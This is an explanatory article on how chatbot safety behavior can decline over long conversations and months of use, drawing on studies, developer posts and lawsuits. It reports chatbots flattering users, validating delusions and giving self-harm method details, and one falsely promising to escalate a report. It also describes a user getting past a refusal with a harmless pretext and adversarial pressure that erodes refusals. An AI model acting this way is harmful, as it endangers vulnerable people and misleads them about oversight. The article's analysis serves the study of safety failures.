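# Decline of chatbot safety behavior over very long conversations and months of use

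## What is meant by declining safety behavior in a chatbot?

Declining safety behavior is a pattern in which a chatbot handles a risky message well early in a conversation but handles a similar one badly many messages later, or after weeks of use by the same person. Safe handling means refusing to help with something dangerous and responding with care to a person who may be at risk, for instance by pointing to a crisis line or by not endorsing a delusional belief. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publicly acknowledged the problem early on in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which said that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows.

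How a chatbot produces a reply determines what can change during use. Nothing in the chatbot wears out, although the word "decline" suggests that something does.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot is a product built around a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of a word. Each user message and each chatbot reply counts here as one turn. A turn's depth is its position in the conversation, so the user's first message is at depth 1 and the chatbot's first reply is at depth 2.

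Not all researchers count this way. *Evaluating Undesirable Dynamics in AI*, the benchmark paper better known as *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), counts a user message and its reply as one turn, so a 100-turn conversation contains 100 replies instead of 50. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, count every message separately but start from 0, so their depth 101 is the 51st reply.

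The model keeps nothing between one reply and the next. OpenAI's developer guide calls each request to a model "independent and stateless," so the software has to resend the earlier messages with each new one to continue a conversation. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide to building on the company's Claude models, explains that each reply then becomes part of the next input. The messages and the reply must all fit in the context window, the text a model can take into account when it writes. The larger Claude windows hold a million tokens, enough for about 5,000 turns of 200 tokens each. When a conversation outgrows the window, a chat product can drop the oldest text or replace earlier parts with a summary.

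The model has the same internal settings at depth 400 as at depth 2, but its input is longer. At depth 400 it continues 399 turns of text, 199 of which are its own replies. The software also usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same input can lead sometimes to a good reply and sometimes to a bad one. Safety can therefore be described by a per-reply failure rate, the probability that a given reply is unsafe.

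### Safety training and the safeguards around the model

A model trained only to continue text has no particular tendency to refuse requests or comfort people. Developers add these tendencies afterwards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual process. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal replies. They then have it write replies to many prompts, rate those replies for correctness, safety and user approval, and adjust the model to make highly rated replies more likely. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and respond with care to people at risk. Anthropic uses the same kind of training for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation on Claude.ai begins.

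Training of this sort changes how likely a model is to give particular replies, but does not install a rule that checks every reply. The change is most reliable for inputs that resemble the training material. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that common methods score a complete reply to a fixed prompt, while a model in use faces conversation histories that its own replies helped shape. The paper proves that two models can have identical training scores even if one gives no unsafe replies over a dialogue and the other gives only unsafe replies. The proof does not show how often real models come close to that extreme, but it does show that safety in a long conversation cannot be inferred directly from the training score.

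Developers therefore put further safeguards around the model. In August 2025 OpenAI listed several for ChatGPT:

- Classifiers, which are programs that label text, check replies and block those that go against the safety training.
- Reminders to take a break appear during very long sessions.
- Human reviewers read conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others. They can ban the account, and the company may refer an imminent threat to the police. At that date it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

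OpenAI later announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. It also added an option for adults to name someone the company may alert if automated systems and trained reviewers find signs of risk, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

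A crisis referral can come from the model or from a separate system. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to mention a hotline in its reply. Anthropic also trains Claude to steer people toward human help, and under the company's self-harm protocol, a separate detection system triggers a banner with crisis services next to the conversation.

These layers can fail separately. A filter that reads one message at a time works the same way at turn 400 as at turn 2, so the length of a conversation cannot weaken it, but it also cannot catch a danger that is visible only across a sequence of messages. Salmani and Lewis therefore argue for safeguards that add up risk over a whole conversation. A model's replies are also not a reliable source of information about the layers outside it. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analyzed more than a million words from one man's exchanges with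 ChatGPT. When the man wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT generated a false promise to escalate the conversation for review inside OpenAI.

### Three time scales

Within a single conversation, everything relevant is in principle in the context window, and depth is a natural measure of length.

A new conversation starts with an empty history, except for any persistent memory (information the product carries over from earlier conversations), so the model may have none of the earlier context that the person brings to it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a request that looks harmless alone but would cause concern alongside warning signs in an earlier chat. Risk can build up this way over ten short conversations.

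Over months, the product and the person change as well. In the year after GPT-4o became a ChatGPT model in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to it, aimed at personality and helpfulness, so anyone who used it daily through that year used several different models under one name. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots in the role of characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of those 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether. People also lose jobs, fall ill and recover in the course of a year, so a difference between someone's first and twelfth months of chats does not by itself show that the chatbot changed.

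### Four explanations for the same bad reply

An invented conversation shows how much a log can leave unclear. Martin tells a chatbot that he feels well and has stopped taking the tablets his psychiatrist prescribed, and asks whether he needs to mention it. At depth 2, the chatbot tells him to call the psychiatrist today. Martin continues the conversation for three weeks, writing about his sister and a business he wants to start, and sometimes returning to the tablets. At depth 400, the chatbot tells him that he knows his own body better than any doctor and that the call can wait.

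Those two replies look like decline when compared, but the rest of the log and other people's logs could support any of four explanations.

In **long-conversation decline**, Martin's question and the product stay the same, but the chance of an unsafe answer rises as the conversation gets longer, say from 1 in 100 at depth 2 to 20 in 100 at depth 400. Martin cannot establish this from his log alone, because it has only one reply at each depth. In a thousand logs like his, unsafe answers would be more common toward the end. If he asked again in a new conversation that same evening, he would almost certainly get the careful answer.

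With **repeated exposure**, the chance of an unsafe reply stays at 1 in 100 throughout, but Martin has now received 200 replies, so he was likely to get an unsafe one eventually. It could as easily have come 40 replies into the conversation, and the next time he mentions the tablets the answer will probably be careful again. Across many logs, unsafe replies are spread evenly, and long logs contain more of them only because they contain more replies.

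**A user whose state worsens.** In this case, Martin's messages change. By depth 399 he has not slept for four nights and believes his sister is sending him signals through the radio. The reply tells him to trust his instincts, as the chatbot has done since depth 60, when he was choosing a name for the business and the advice was harmless. The model responds to each kind of message as it always has, but Martin now sends a kind it handles badly. Starting a new conversation would not help him, because the same message at depth 1 would get the same reply.

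**A changed product.** A chatbot's replies can get worse because the company changed the model. In the log, the replies about the tablets are careful until Thursday and flatter the user from Saturday. Other people's logs change on the same date, including conversations that began on Saturday. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI completed the rollout of a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their own interests. The company found that the model was validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions, and began a full rollback on April 28. Someone in the middle of a long conversation that weekend could have seen the replies suddenly get worse for a reason unrelated to the conversation's length.

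In the strict sense, safety behavior declines only if the failure rate per reply rises as the conversation grows, comparing replies to similar messages. Without that comparison, a user whose state worsens will raise the failure rate even if the model's behavior hasn't changed. The distinction makes no difference to Martin, who puts off the call under every account, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to prevent the next case. Starting a fresh conversation would help against decline over a long conversation but would do nothing about a model that flatters from the first reply. The accounts can also be true together, since agreeable replies may worsen Martin's state and lead him to send messages that the model handles less well.

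### How far the evidence separates them

Salmani and Lewis come closest to measuring decline in the strict sense, because they scored every reply and tracked the scores by depth in the conversation. A simulated user, played by a language model, kept pressing for the same harmful goal. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request, but only 15% to 44% were safe at depth 101, by their count. They also scored the simulated user's messages, which generally grew milder as the replies grew less safe. This is evidence against worsening messages as the explanation for the decline. However, they do not attribute the decline to length itself, since repeated requests and earlier concessions also accumulate as a conversation gets longer.

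Other tests leave more room for interpretation. *TAF-MED* (2026) ran 4,000 conversations with three replies each, in which the user declares an intention to treat themselves. The unsafe share rose from 26.4% of first replies to 63.0% of second replies, then fell to 53.1% of third replies, while 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. That last figure cannot be lower than the highest per-reply figure, so quoting it alone would make any chatbot look worse as conversations get longer. The jump at the second reply also reflects more than depth, because when the first reply was safe, the unsafe share of second replies ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the kind of follow-up question.

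*CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of companion chatbots, found more unsafe dialogues as the number of turns rose, and for eight of the ten models this increase held at every step. Of the seven-reply dialogues that became unsafe, 16% did so at the first reply. That is close to the one in seven, or about 14%, expected if every reply had the same small chance of being unsafe, so the later failures don't by themselves show that safety declined during the conversation.

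Studies of real users are also harder to interpret because the users' messages aren't held fixed. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, partly address this by estimating how a chatbot responds given the user's state in the latest message. In their data, 110 people talked with GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks, with memory switched on. When users expressed inner distress, the probability that the chatbot asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The mix of user states showed no detectable shift that could account for this, so the chatbot's own behavior did change. It is harder to say whether it became less safe, because over the same weeks it set boundaries or referred people to outside help more often.

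Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had far more data but were less able to separate possible explanations. They classified over 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, looking for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. The share of such exchanges rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Two new Claude models had come out shortly before, which is consistent with a change in the product, but a release alone should have caused a sudden jump, and the rise took months. Users also showed more signs of vulnerability, perhaps because more vulnerable people were leaving ratings or because people had become more willing to confide. Sharma and colleagues could not attribute the rise to any single cause. They also did not follow individuals from one conversation to the next, so their data cannot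 show whether the replies to any one person got worse.

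## What have developers admitted about long conversations?

Developers can see far more conversations than outside researchers can, and they already have the data to compare a model's replies at different points in a conversation. Their statements about long conversations therefore deserve attention even without numbers. OpenAI made the most direct statement on August 26, 2025.

### OpenAI's post of August 26, 2025

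Maria and Matt Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked with ChatGPT for months. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* the same Tuesday, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted. The company did not mention the suit in the post. It referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, and said it had planned to write more after its next major update but thought it important to do so now.

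OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that it had "learned over time" that they can be less reliable in long ones: "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT at first correctly answers a mention of suicidal intent with a hotline, but "after many messages over a long period of time" its reply might go against the safeguards. The next day, a spokesperson repeated this almost word for word to Gizmodo for *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* (2025).

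That paragraph contains a weaker claim and a stronger one. The weaker claim is that long conversations are less reliable, which repeated exposure alone could explain. The stronger claim is that safety training "degrades" as the exchange grows, which would be long-conversation decline in the strict sense. The hotline example doesn't show which claim OpenAI had evidence for. Like Martin's log, it has one good reply early on and one bad reply much later, and OpenAI did not specify whether the person's later message resembled the first. The phrase "over a long period of time" could also refer to the conversation's length or to calendar time, during which the company may have changed the model.

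OpenAI gave no failure rate for short or long conversations, so the rate could rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 or from 1 in 100 to 20 in 100. It also did not say how long a conversation runs before the trouble starts, and "many messages" could mean 40 or 4,000. It did not give a cause or say when it had learned of the problem. The post's one figure on mental health emergencies is that GPT-5, which had become the default model that month, reduced non-ideal responses by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI did not break that figure down by conversation length, so the whole improvement could be in the first few replies.

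In the same post, OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was. The software blocks text when the classifier's severity estimate exceeds a set threshold, and OpenAI wrote that it was adjusting the thresholds. The company did not link the underestimates to conversation length.

The two failures can compound, though. When a filter checks the model's replies, an unsafe one reaches the user only if the model writes it and the filter misses it. Suppose the share of the model's replies that are unsafe rises from 1 in 100 to 20 in 100 over a conversation, and the filter catches nine out of ten unsafe replies throughout. The user then receives 1 unsafe reply in 1,000 at the start and 20 in 1,000 later. If the filter catches only half, those figures become 5 and 100. The weaker filter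 therefore lets through 4 more unsafe replies per 1,000 at the start and 80 more later, even though its catch rate stays the same.

### What OpenAI wrote before and after

Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had in rare instances failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also mentioned the overly agreeable update it had rolled back that spring. From that day, ChatGPT would show a pop-up during long sessions asking users whether it was a good time for a break. OpenAI presented the reminders as a way to keep people in control of their time. It did not suggest that replies might become less safe as a session went on, or connect the missed signs of delusion to conversation length.

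After the August 26 post, OpenAI did not consistently mention long conversations. Its September 2 plan for the next 120 days listed four focus areas from the week before, and long conversations were not one of them. The omission may be innocent, because the four areas were the August post's future plans, and that post had listed long conversations among the faults OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), an October overview of its safeguards, also doesn't mention conversation length, but it is short and leaves out a great deal.

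Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported over 95% reliability for the company's latest models in longer conversations, which it called "a particularly challenging setting we've mentioned before." The post still gave no figure for the models people had been using in August. A chart caption says the October model's safety "holds up better over long conversations," which suggests that OpenAI was by then tracking safety against conversation length. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it had new evaluations simulating extended conversations about mental health.

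OpenAI's statements in spring 2026 addressed a somewhat different problem. In April, it wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, that some risks become clear only over time, because a message that seems harmless alone can be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. In May, OpenAI extended the point to suicide and self-harm and reported relative improvements, but did not give the starting rates.

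Martin's case shows how the two accounts differ. In the August 2025 account, he asks about his tablets twice and gets a worse answer the second time. For the 2026 account, suppose he mentions at depth 20 that he has stopped taking them, and at depth 300, after weeks of talk about his business, asks for tips on working through the night. The question is ordinary by itself. A model that treats it that way has failed to use what Martin told it, though it is no less careful than it was at depth 2. A fresh conversation would probably help him in the first case, but in the second it would remove the one message that makes the question alarming.

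In its April and May 2026 posts, OpenAI described danger that builds up in the user's messages, but did not repeat its earlier admission that safety training may degrade. It came closer to that admission in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), when writing about models that work alone on long tasks. There it reported that its models had been worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them for this kept a model aligned for longer.

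### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft had described trouble with long chats two and a half years before OpenAI's post. In February 2023, a week into the preview of the chatbot built into its Bing search engine, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions (the fifteenth comes at depth 29), Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or outside its "designed tone." Microsoft suggested two causes: a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes took on the tone of the messages it received.

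The company soon capped sessions at five exchanges, or ten turns as counted here. A second post, *The new Bing & Edge*, explained that the software had to clear the context after each session "so the model won't get confused." The cap had little effect on most users. By Microsoft's figures, the vast majority found their answers within five exchanges, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

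Microsoft gave the conversation length at which problems appeared, two possible causes and a remedy. OpenAI's August post omits these details or leaves them vague. But the problems Microsoft described were repetition and tone. Neither of its posts concerns a person at risk, and a chatbot that turns rude after 15 questions may still recommend a crisis line.

Anthropic has published more numbers. In December 2025 Anthropic wrote that models' behavior "sometimes evolves" over a conversation as the user shares more context, and reported three separate tests on suicide and self-harm. The first used single messages that showed clear risk. The second used conversations of several turns. For the third, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared from older Claude models, some of which had handled them badly, and had a newer model continue from the middle. The scores are the share of cases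 in which the model responded appropriately:

| Model | Single message, clear risk | Several turns | Continuing an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three tests differ in more than length, so a drop across a row can't be put down to length alone. In the second test, Anthropic also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions, offered resources without being overbearing and avoided refusing too much, so a model could lose marks for faults that have little to do with danger. Anthropic gave no conversation lengths for any of the tests. Opus 4.5 also did better on the third test than on the second, although Anthropic calls the third one harder. The table does show that a score near 98% on single messages is a poor guide to a model's scores on the other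 two tests. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are 1.4 percentage points apart on the first test and 55 points apart on the third.

Anthropic also explained the third test's results by saying that the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes changing direction "a bit like steering a ship that's already moving." The models did worse on a similar test for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected those conversations for bad replies, so some of them may have needed no correcting, but it concluded that all three models had significant room for improvement. It attributed the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and pushback.

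Anthropic's April 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published in its *System Prompts*, mentions a "long_conversation_reminder" that the company can attach to the end of a user's message to help Claude "remember its instructions over long conversations." This suggests that Anthropic expects instructions to hold less well as conversations get longer, though the company may simply have been cautious. OpenAI's sentence about degrading safety training is the most direct of these developer statements, but also one of the least specific.

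### Candid disclosure or a known defect?

The August post can be read generously because OpenAI volunteered a weakness that outsiders could not easily have measured, even though it faced a wrongful-death suit in which its opponents could quote the admission to a jury. It chose an example about suicide when a milder one would have served, and two months later it reported results from a new test of long conversations. *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), a Psychiatric Times commentary dated the same day as the post, called OpenAI's acknowledgment of harm to vulnerable users "surprising and encouraging news" but doubted its sincerity because of the company's history of putting profit before safety.

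The harsher reading starts from the words "learned over time," which imply that OpenAI knew of the problem before the day of the suit. By August 4, physicians were already helping it build scoring guides for what it called "complex, multi-turn conversations," and it had a feature that detected long sessions. That feature would have been a natural place for a warning, but it only suggested that users take a break. Microsoft's experience had also made conversation length an obvious thing for OpenAI to test, since the Bing chatbot ran on ChatGPT technology, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* pointed out at the time.

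The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which represents the Raine family with the firm Edelson PC, went further, announcing that the lawyers expected to submit evidence that OpenAI's own safety team had objected to the release of GPT-4o. State governments have since made broader charges. Florida's attorney general alleged in a *Complaint* (2026) that the company pursued growth "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT." Eight more states sued in October 2026 over safety claims they call unfounded, and cited warnings from whistleblowers, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. California sued in November over deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). These are all allegations, and even proof that the safety team objected would not show that anyone at OpenAI knew in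 May 2024 that safeguards weakened over long conversations, because a safety team can object to a release for many reasons.

The post supports part of the harsher reading. On August 26, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, so it was then offering the public a product with a weakness it knew about. The post doesn't establish whether OpenAI knew this when it released GPT-4o. The phrase "learned over time" fits equally well whether the company found the problem in use or knowingly shipped the product with it. Disclosing the problem in August also doesn't rule out that OpenAI should have done so in the spring. It remains unclear when someone at the company first saw evidence that safety fell with conversation length, though internal test results or incident reports could show this.

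OpenAI's defense in court does not supply it either. In November 2025 the company denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death, arguing that he had worked around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had pointed him to support resources more than 100 times, The Decoder reported. The family disputes that account. The number of referrals is compatible with OpenAI's August post, which described a chatbot that gives the right referral early and may fail much later. To compare the two, a court would need to know where in the conversations the referrals came and what ChatGPT wrote after them.

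## What do the lawsuits say happened over weeks and months?

Much of what the public knows about people who came to harm after months of chatbot use comes from lawsuits. A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out what the plaintiff intends to prove. Some complaints against chatbot companies quote private conversations that outsiders could not otherwise read, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose those quotations before any jury had heard the other side. Several of the cases concern deaths by suicide. In the United States, anyone in crisis or worried about someone else can call or text 988 at any hour.

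A claim can succeed if the chatbot was unsafe and caused harm, whether the unsafe replies began on the first day or in the sixth month, so plaintiffs do not have to show that replies got worse as a conversation grew. Some plaintiffs therefore allege that the same person received unsafe replies both early and late in their use, and the details of the timeline are more informative than the general allegation.

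### Adam Raine

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine's parents give a detailed account of their son's use of ChatGPT. In outline, they allege:

- **September 2024.** Adam starts using ChatGPT regularly, mostly for homework.
- **Late fall 2024.** He writes about loneliness and about feeling nothing after a bereavement. ChatGPT explains emotional numbness and offers to keep talking, but does not suggest a mental health professional.
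- **December 2024.** He confides that he finds the thought of suicide calming. ChatGPT replies that he is not alone and that many anxious people find solace in similar thoughts.
- **January 2025.** ChatGPT begins to answer questions about methods, sometimes adding crisis resources.
- **February 12, 2025.** OpenAI takes suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and tells the model to "take extra care" instead.
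- **March 2025.** Adam spends an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT and tells it that he has attempted suicide. It suggests that he reach out for help, carries on the conversation, and at one point advises him against confiding in his mother.
- **April 11, 2025.** Adam dies by suicide at 16.

In the Raines' account, ChatGPT's replies were poor early on. They describe no initial period in which it handled Adam's distress well, and the December reply they quote does not direct him to outside help. They blame an instruction OpenAI adopted in May 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o. Under it, the model was to give users who discussed suicide a space to feel heard, and never to "change or quit the conversation." Such an instruction would affect replies equally at any point in a conversation.

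But the Raines also offer other explanations. They quote OpenAI's August 2025 statement that safety training may degrade, and add that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in OpenAI's single-message tests but 73.5% in dialogues of several turns. Harder prompts could account for some of that gap. They also blame the February rule change, after which they say Adam's use "skyrocketed." Finally, they allege that OpenAI had told GPT-4o to assume good intentions, and that it therefore disregarded months of evidence each time Adam wrote.

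Lawyers can plead all of these explanations together, but as with Martin's log, they are separate, and a fuller record could help tell them apart. If the May 2024 instruction was the cause, a similar message should have gotten a similar reply in December and in March. If the model ignored the earlier evidence, it would have replied much the same way in a new conversation.

The Raines' numbers do not show whether the chatbot's replies got worse. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, rising from 2 or 3 a week in December to over 20 a week by April. Adam's total use grew about as fast, from "a few dozen" chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. (The Raines also mention days with over 650 messages, which fits if a chat means one message and its reply.) If "a few dozen" means 30, flagged messages were roughly 1 in 100 chats in both periods.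 Twenty warnings a week is far more alarming than two, and the Raines have a strong argument that someone at OpenAI should have seen them. But the count would have risen this much even if the chatbot's replies had been the same in April as in December.

They also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT against 213 by Adam. That ratio is hard to interpret, because chatbots usually write more than their users do, and a reply that recommends a suicide hotline would count as a mention too.

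### Ordinary use followed by a sudden turn

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on November 6, 2025, four from the families of people who had died and three from survivors. One survivor is Allan Brooks, the user whose ChatGPT conversations Adler analyzed. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario, began using ChatGPT in 2023 for emails and other work tasks. He alleges that it was a useful tool for nearly two years and then changed without warning. He is suing over a delusional disorder that he attributes to ChatGPT.

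Brooks blames a change in the product, but his timeline would also fit a decline in safety behavior over a long conversation, because someone can use a chatbot for two years without ever having a long conversation. A person who wants help with an email usually stops after a few turns, and could do that every working day for two years without going past 20 turns in any conversation. A first conversation of hundreds of turns might then feel like a sudden change in the product, even if OpenAI had changed nothing that week.

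The lawyers behind the seven suits asked for one judge to handle them together with the Raine case. Their petition, which accompanies the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), stresses that all eight cases concern GPT-4o and harms from April 2025 or later. The plaintiffs had very different histories with the chatbot. Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity professional, had discovered it when it first came out, according to his *Amended Complaint* (2025). The fact that people with such different histories were harmed while using the same model suggests that the product contributed.

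However, the lawyers had a reason to bring similar cases, since they had to persuade the court that the suits shared common questions of fact. They were also investigating dozens of other claims at the time. And the Raines object to replies from as early as December 2024, which makes April 2025 a less natural starting point.

A suit against Google over its chatbot Gemini also involves a change of model. Joel Gavalas sued in March 2026 over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. Jonathan's trouble allegedly began after he upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026* (2026). The ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* reports the father's allegation that Gemini convinced Jonathan that it was conscious, that they were in love, and that he had been chosen to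 lead a war to free it. Gemini also allegedly told Jonathan that his father was a foreign agent and sent him on a violent mission near Miami's airport, but no attack took place. Jonathan died by suicide on October 2.

Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* says the interactions lasted two months and ended in what the father calls a "four-day descent." He is therefore alleging a steep worsening near the end. But he also alleges that Google designed Gemini never to break character, a fault that would have been present from the first reply. Because Jonathan switched models just before the two months began, the effects of the upgrade and of his lengthening use are hard to separate from outside.

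### Beliefs that grew with the conversation

Two suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut who killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in California state court that December. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court about three weeks later.

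Soelberg had divorced in 2018 and had struggled with alcohol. Lyons alleges that when he turned to ChatGPT for advice, it fed his beliefs about conspirators in the government and told him he had uncovered a global plot. It then allegedly told him that his love had brought the program to life. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that ChatGPT later told him his friends were trying to kill him and his mother was spying on him. The conversations took place over several months and hundreds of hours, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

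The replies in this sequence become more dangerous, since agreeing that a man's mother is spying on him is worse than agreeing that the government is corrupt. But neither estate's account requires the model's safeguards to have weakened. The bank alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking, and Lyons describes a delusional world that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe." A chatbot that agreed with everything from the first day could produce the same sequence, because Soelberg's beliefs got worse.

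That would make Soelberg's case resemble the version of Martin's in which his own state worsens. The important difference is that Martin's chatbot only endorsed what he told it, while both estates allege that ChatGPT added to Soelberg's story, so that each reply gave him something new to believe and write about. This pattern, in which user and chatbot strengthen a false belief turn by turn, is called a delusional spiral. If it happened as alleged, Soelberg's worsening state was partly an effect of the earlier replies, and separating his contribution from ChatGPT's would require the whole exchange in order. The bank drew on conversations that Soelberg had posted to social media, so its quotations were selected first by him and then by the lawyers.

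### Roles that a chatbot takes on

Megan Garcia filed the first of the well-known cases in October 2024 against Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. Her son Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, at 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies programmed its chatbots to present themselves as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover," according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

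Those would be faults in the design of a companion chatbot rather than a decline. A character that poses as a therapist does so in its first reply. In Garcia's account, months of use matter mainly because of their effect on Sewell, who she says came to want to live only in the world of the app. Even if the chatbot behaved the same way in February 2024 as it had the previous April, it could have been far more dangerous to him by then. Her criticism of chatbot memory does depend on time. In testimony to the US Senate in September 2025, Garcia (2025) described memory that captures a "psychiatric profile" of children, and such a profile takes many conversations to build.

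ChatGPT also allegedly took on a role with Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, but only after years of ordinary use. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Mathias started using it in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT became a kind of philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas that he had not asked about. When he wrote about suicide in late March 2026, ChatGPT allegedly romanticized death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. He died in April, and his father sued on October 14.

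The Habibs do allege that ChatGPT's replies changed over time, since they had no complaint about the homework help. It is less clear that the length of the conversations had much to do with the change. The family's lawyer describes "months of philosophical conversations," while Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, quoted by Tech Justice Law (2026), describes "a few conversations" over three months. By the father's count, the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, which would suggest that at least some sessions were long. But from his description, a change of subject could explain the different replies just as well as the depth of the conversations could. By the family's account, ChatGPT's response was already unsafe when Mathias first disclosed suicidal thoughts. That differs from the pattern in OpenAI's hotline example, where a good reply comes first.

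Mathias wrote about suicide five months after OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in longer conversations for its latest models. Even if every allegation is true, his case cannot contradict that figure, because a model that replies well 95% of the time still replies badly one time in twenty. The family also says that he had no history of mental health problems, and that a police investigation found no cause for his death in his family or emotional life. In Adam Raine's case, by contrast, the boy's history is central to OpenAI's defense.

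### How the companies answer

In its November 25, 2025 answer to the Raines, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and based its denial on a full reading of the chats. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Adam had told the chatbot he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. He had also told it that he repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

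The Raines openly acknowledge this history, and one of the messages they quote mentions suicidal thoughts from about the age of 11. The parties dispute its significance. A long history makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused the death, because Adam's condition might have worsened without ChatGPT. The history is a much weaker reply to the charge that the safeguards were inadequate, since safeguards exist largely for people already at risk.

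OpenAI also attributed the harm to "misuse" of its product, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, and cited its user agreement, which bars minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's persistent memory had recorded that Adam was 16. If so, OpenAI's system had information showing that he was breaking the terms and kept responding to him.

OpenAI's strongest figure is its count of more than 100 referrals. The Raines acknowledge that ChatGPT offered crisis resources but call them perfunctory. One hundred referrals would be about one for every four of the 377 flagged messages, although some of those messages may have been ChatGPT's own. A reply can also contain both a hotline number and an unsafe answer, so OpenAI could accurately count the same reply as a referral that the Raines accurately quote as a failure.

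OpenAI claims that Adam worked around its safeguards. In one exchange from March, ChatGPT resisted a dangerous question and gave crisis resources, then answered after he offered a harmless reason for asking. OpenAI can cite this as a user evading a safeguard that worked, but the Raines reply that ChatGPT had invited that kind of reason in an earlier message. Their complaint quotes the exchange selectively, reducing ChatGPT's refusal to a few words in brackets and then quoting the unsafe answer. OpenAI told PolitiFact that the family had used "selective portions" of the chats that need more context, and it gave the court full transcripts under seal.

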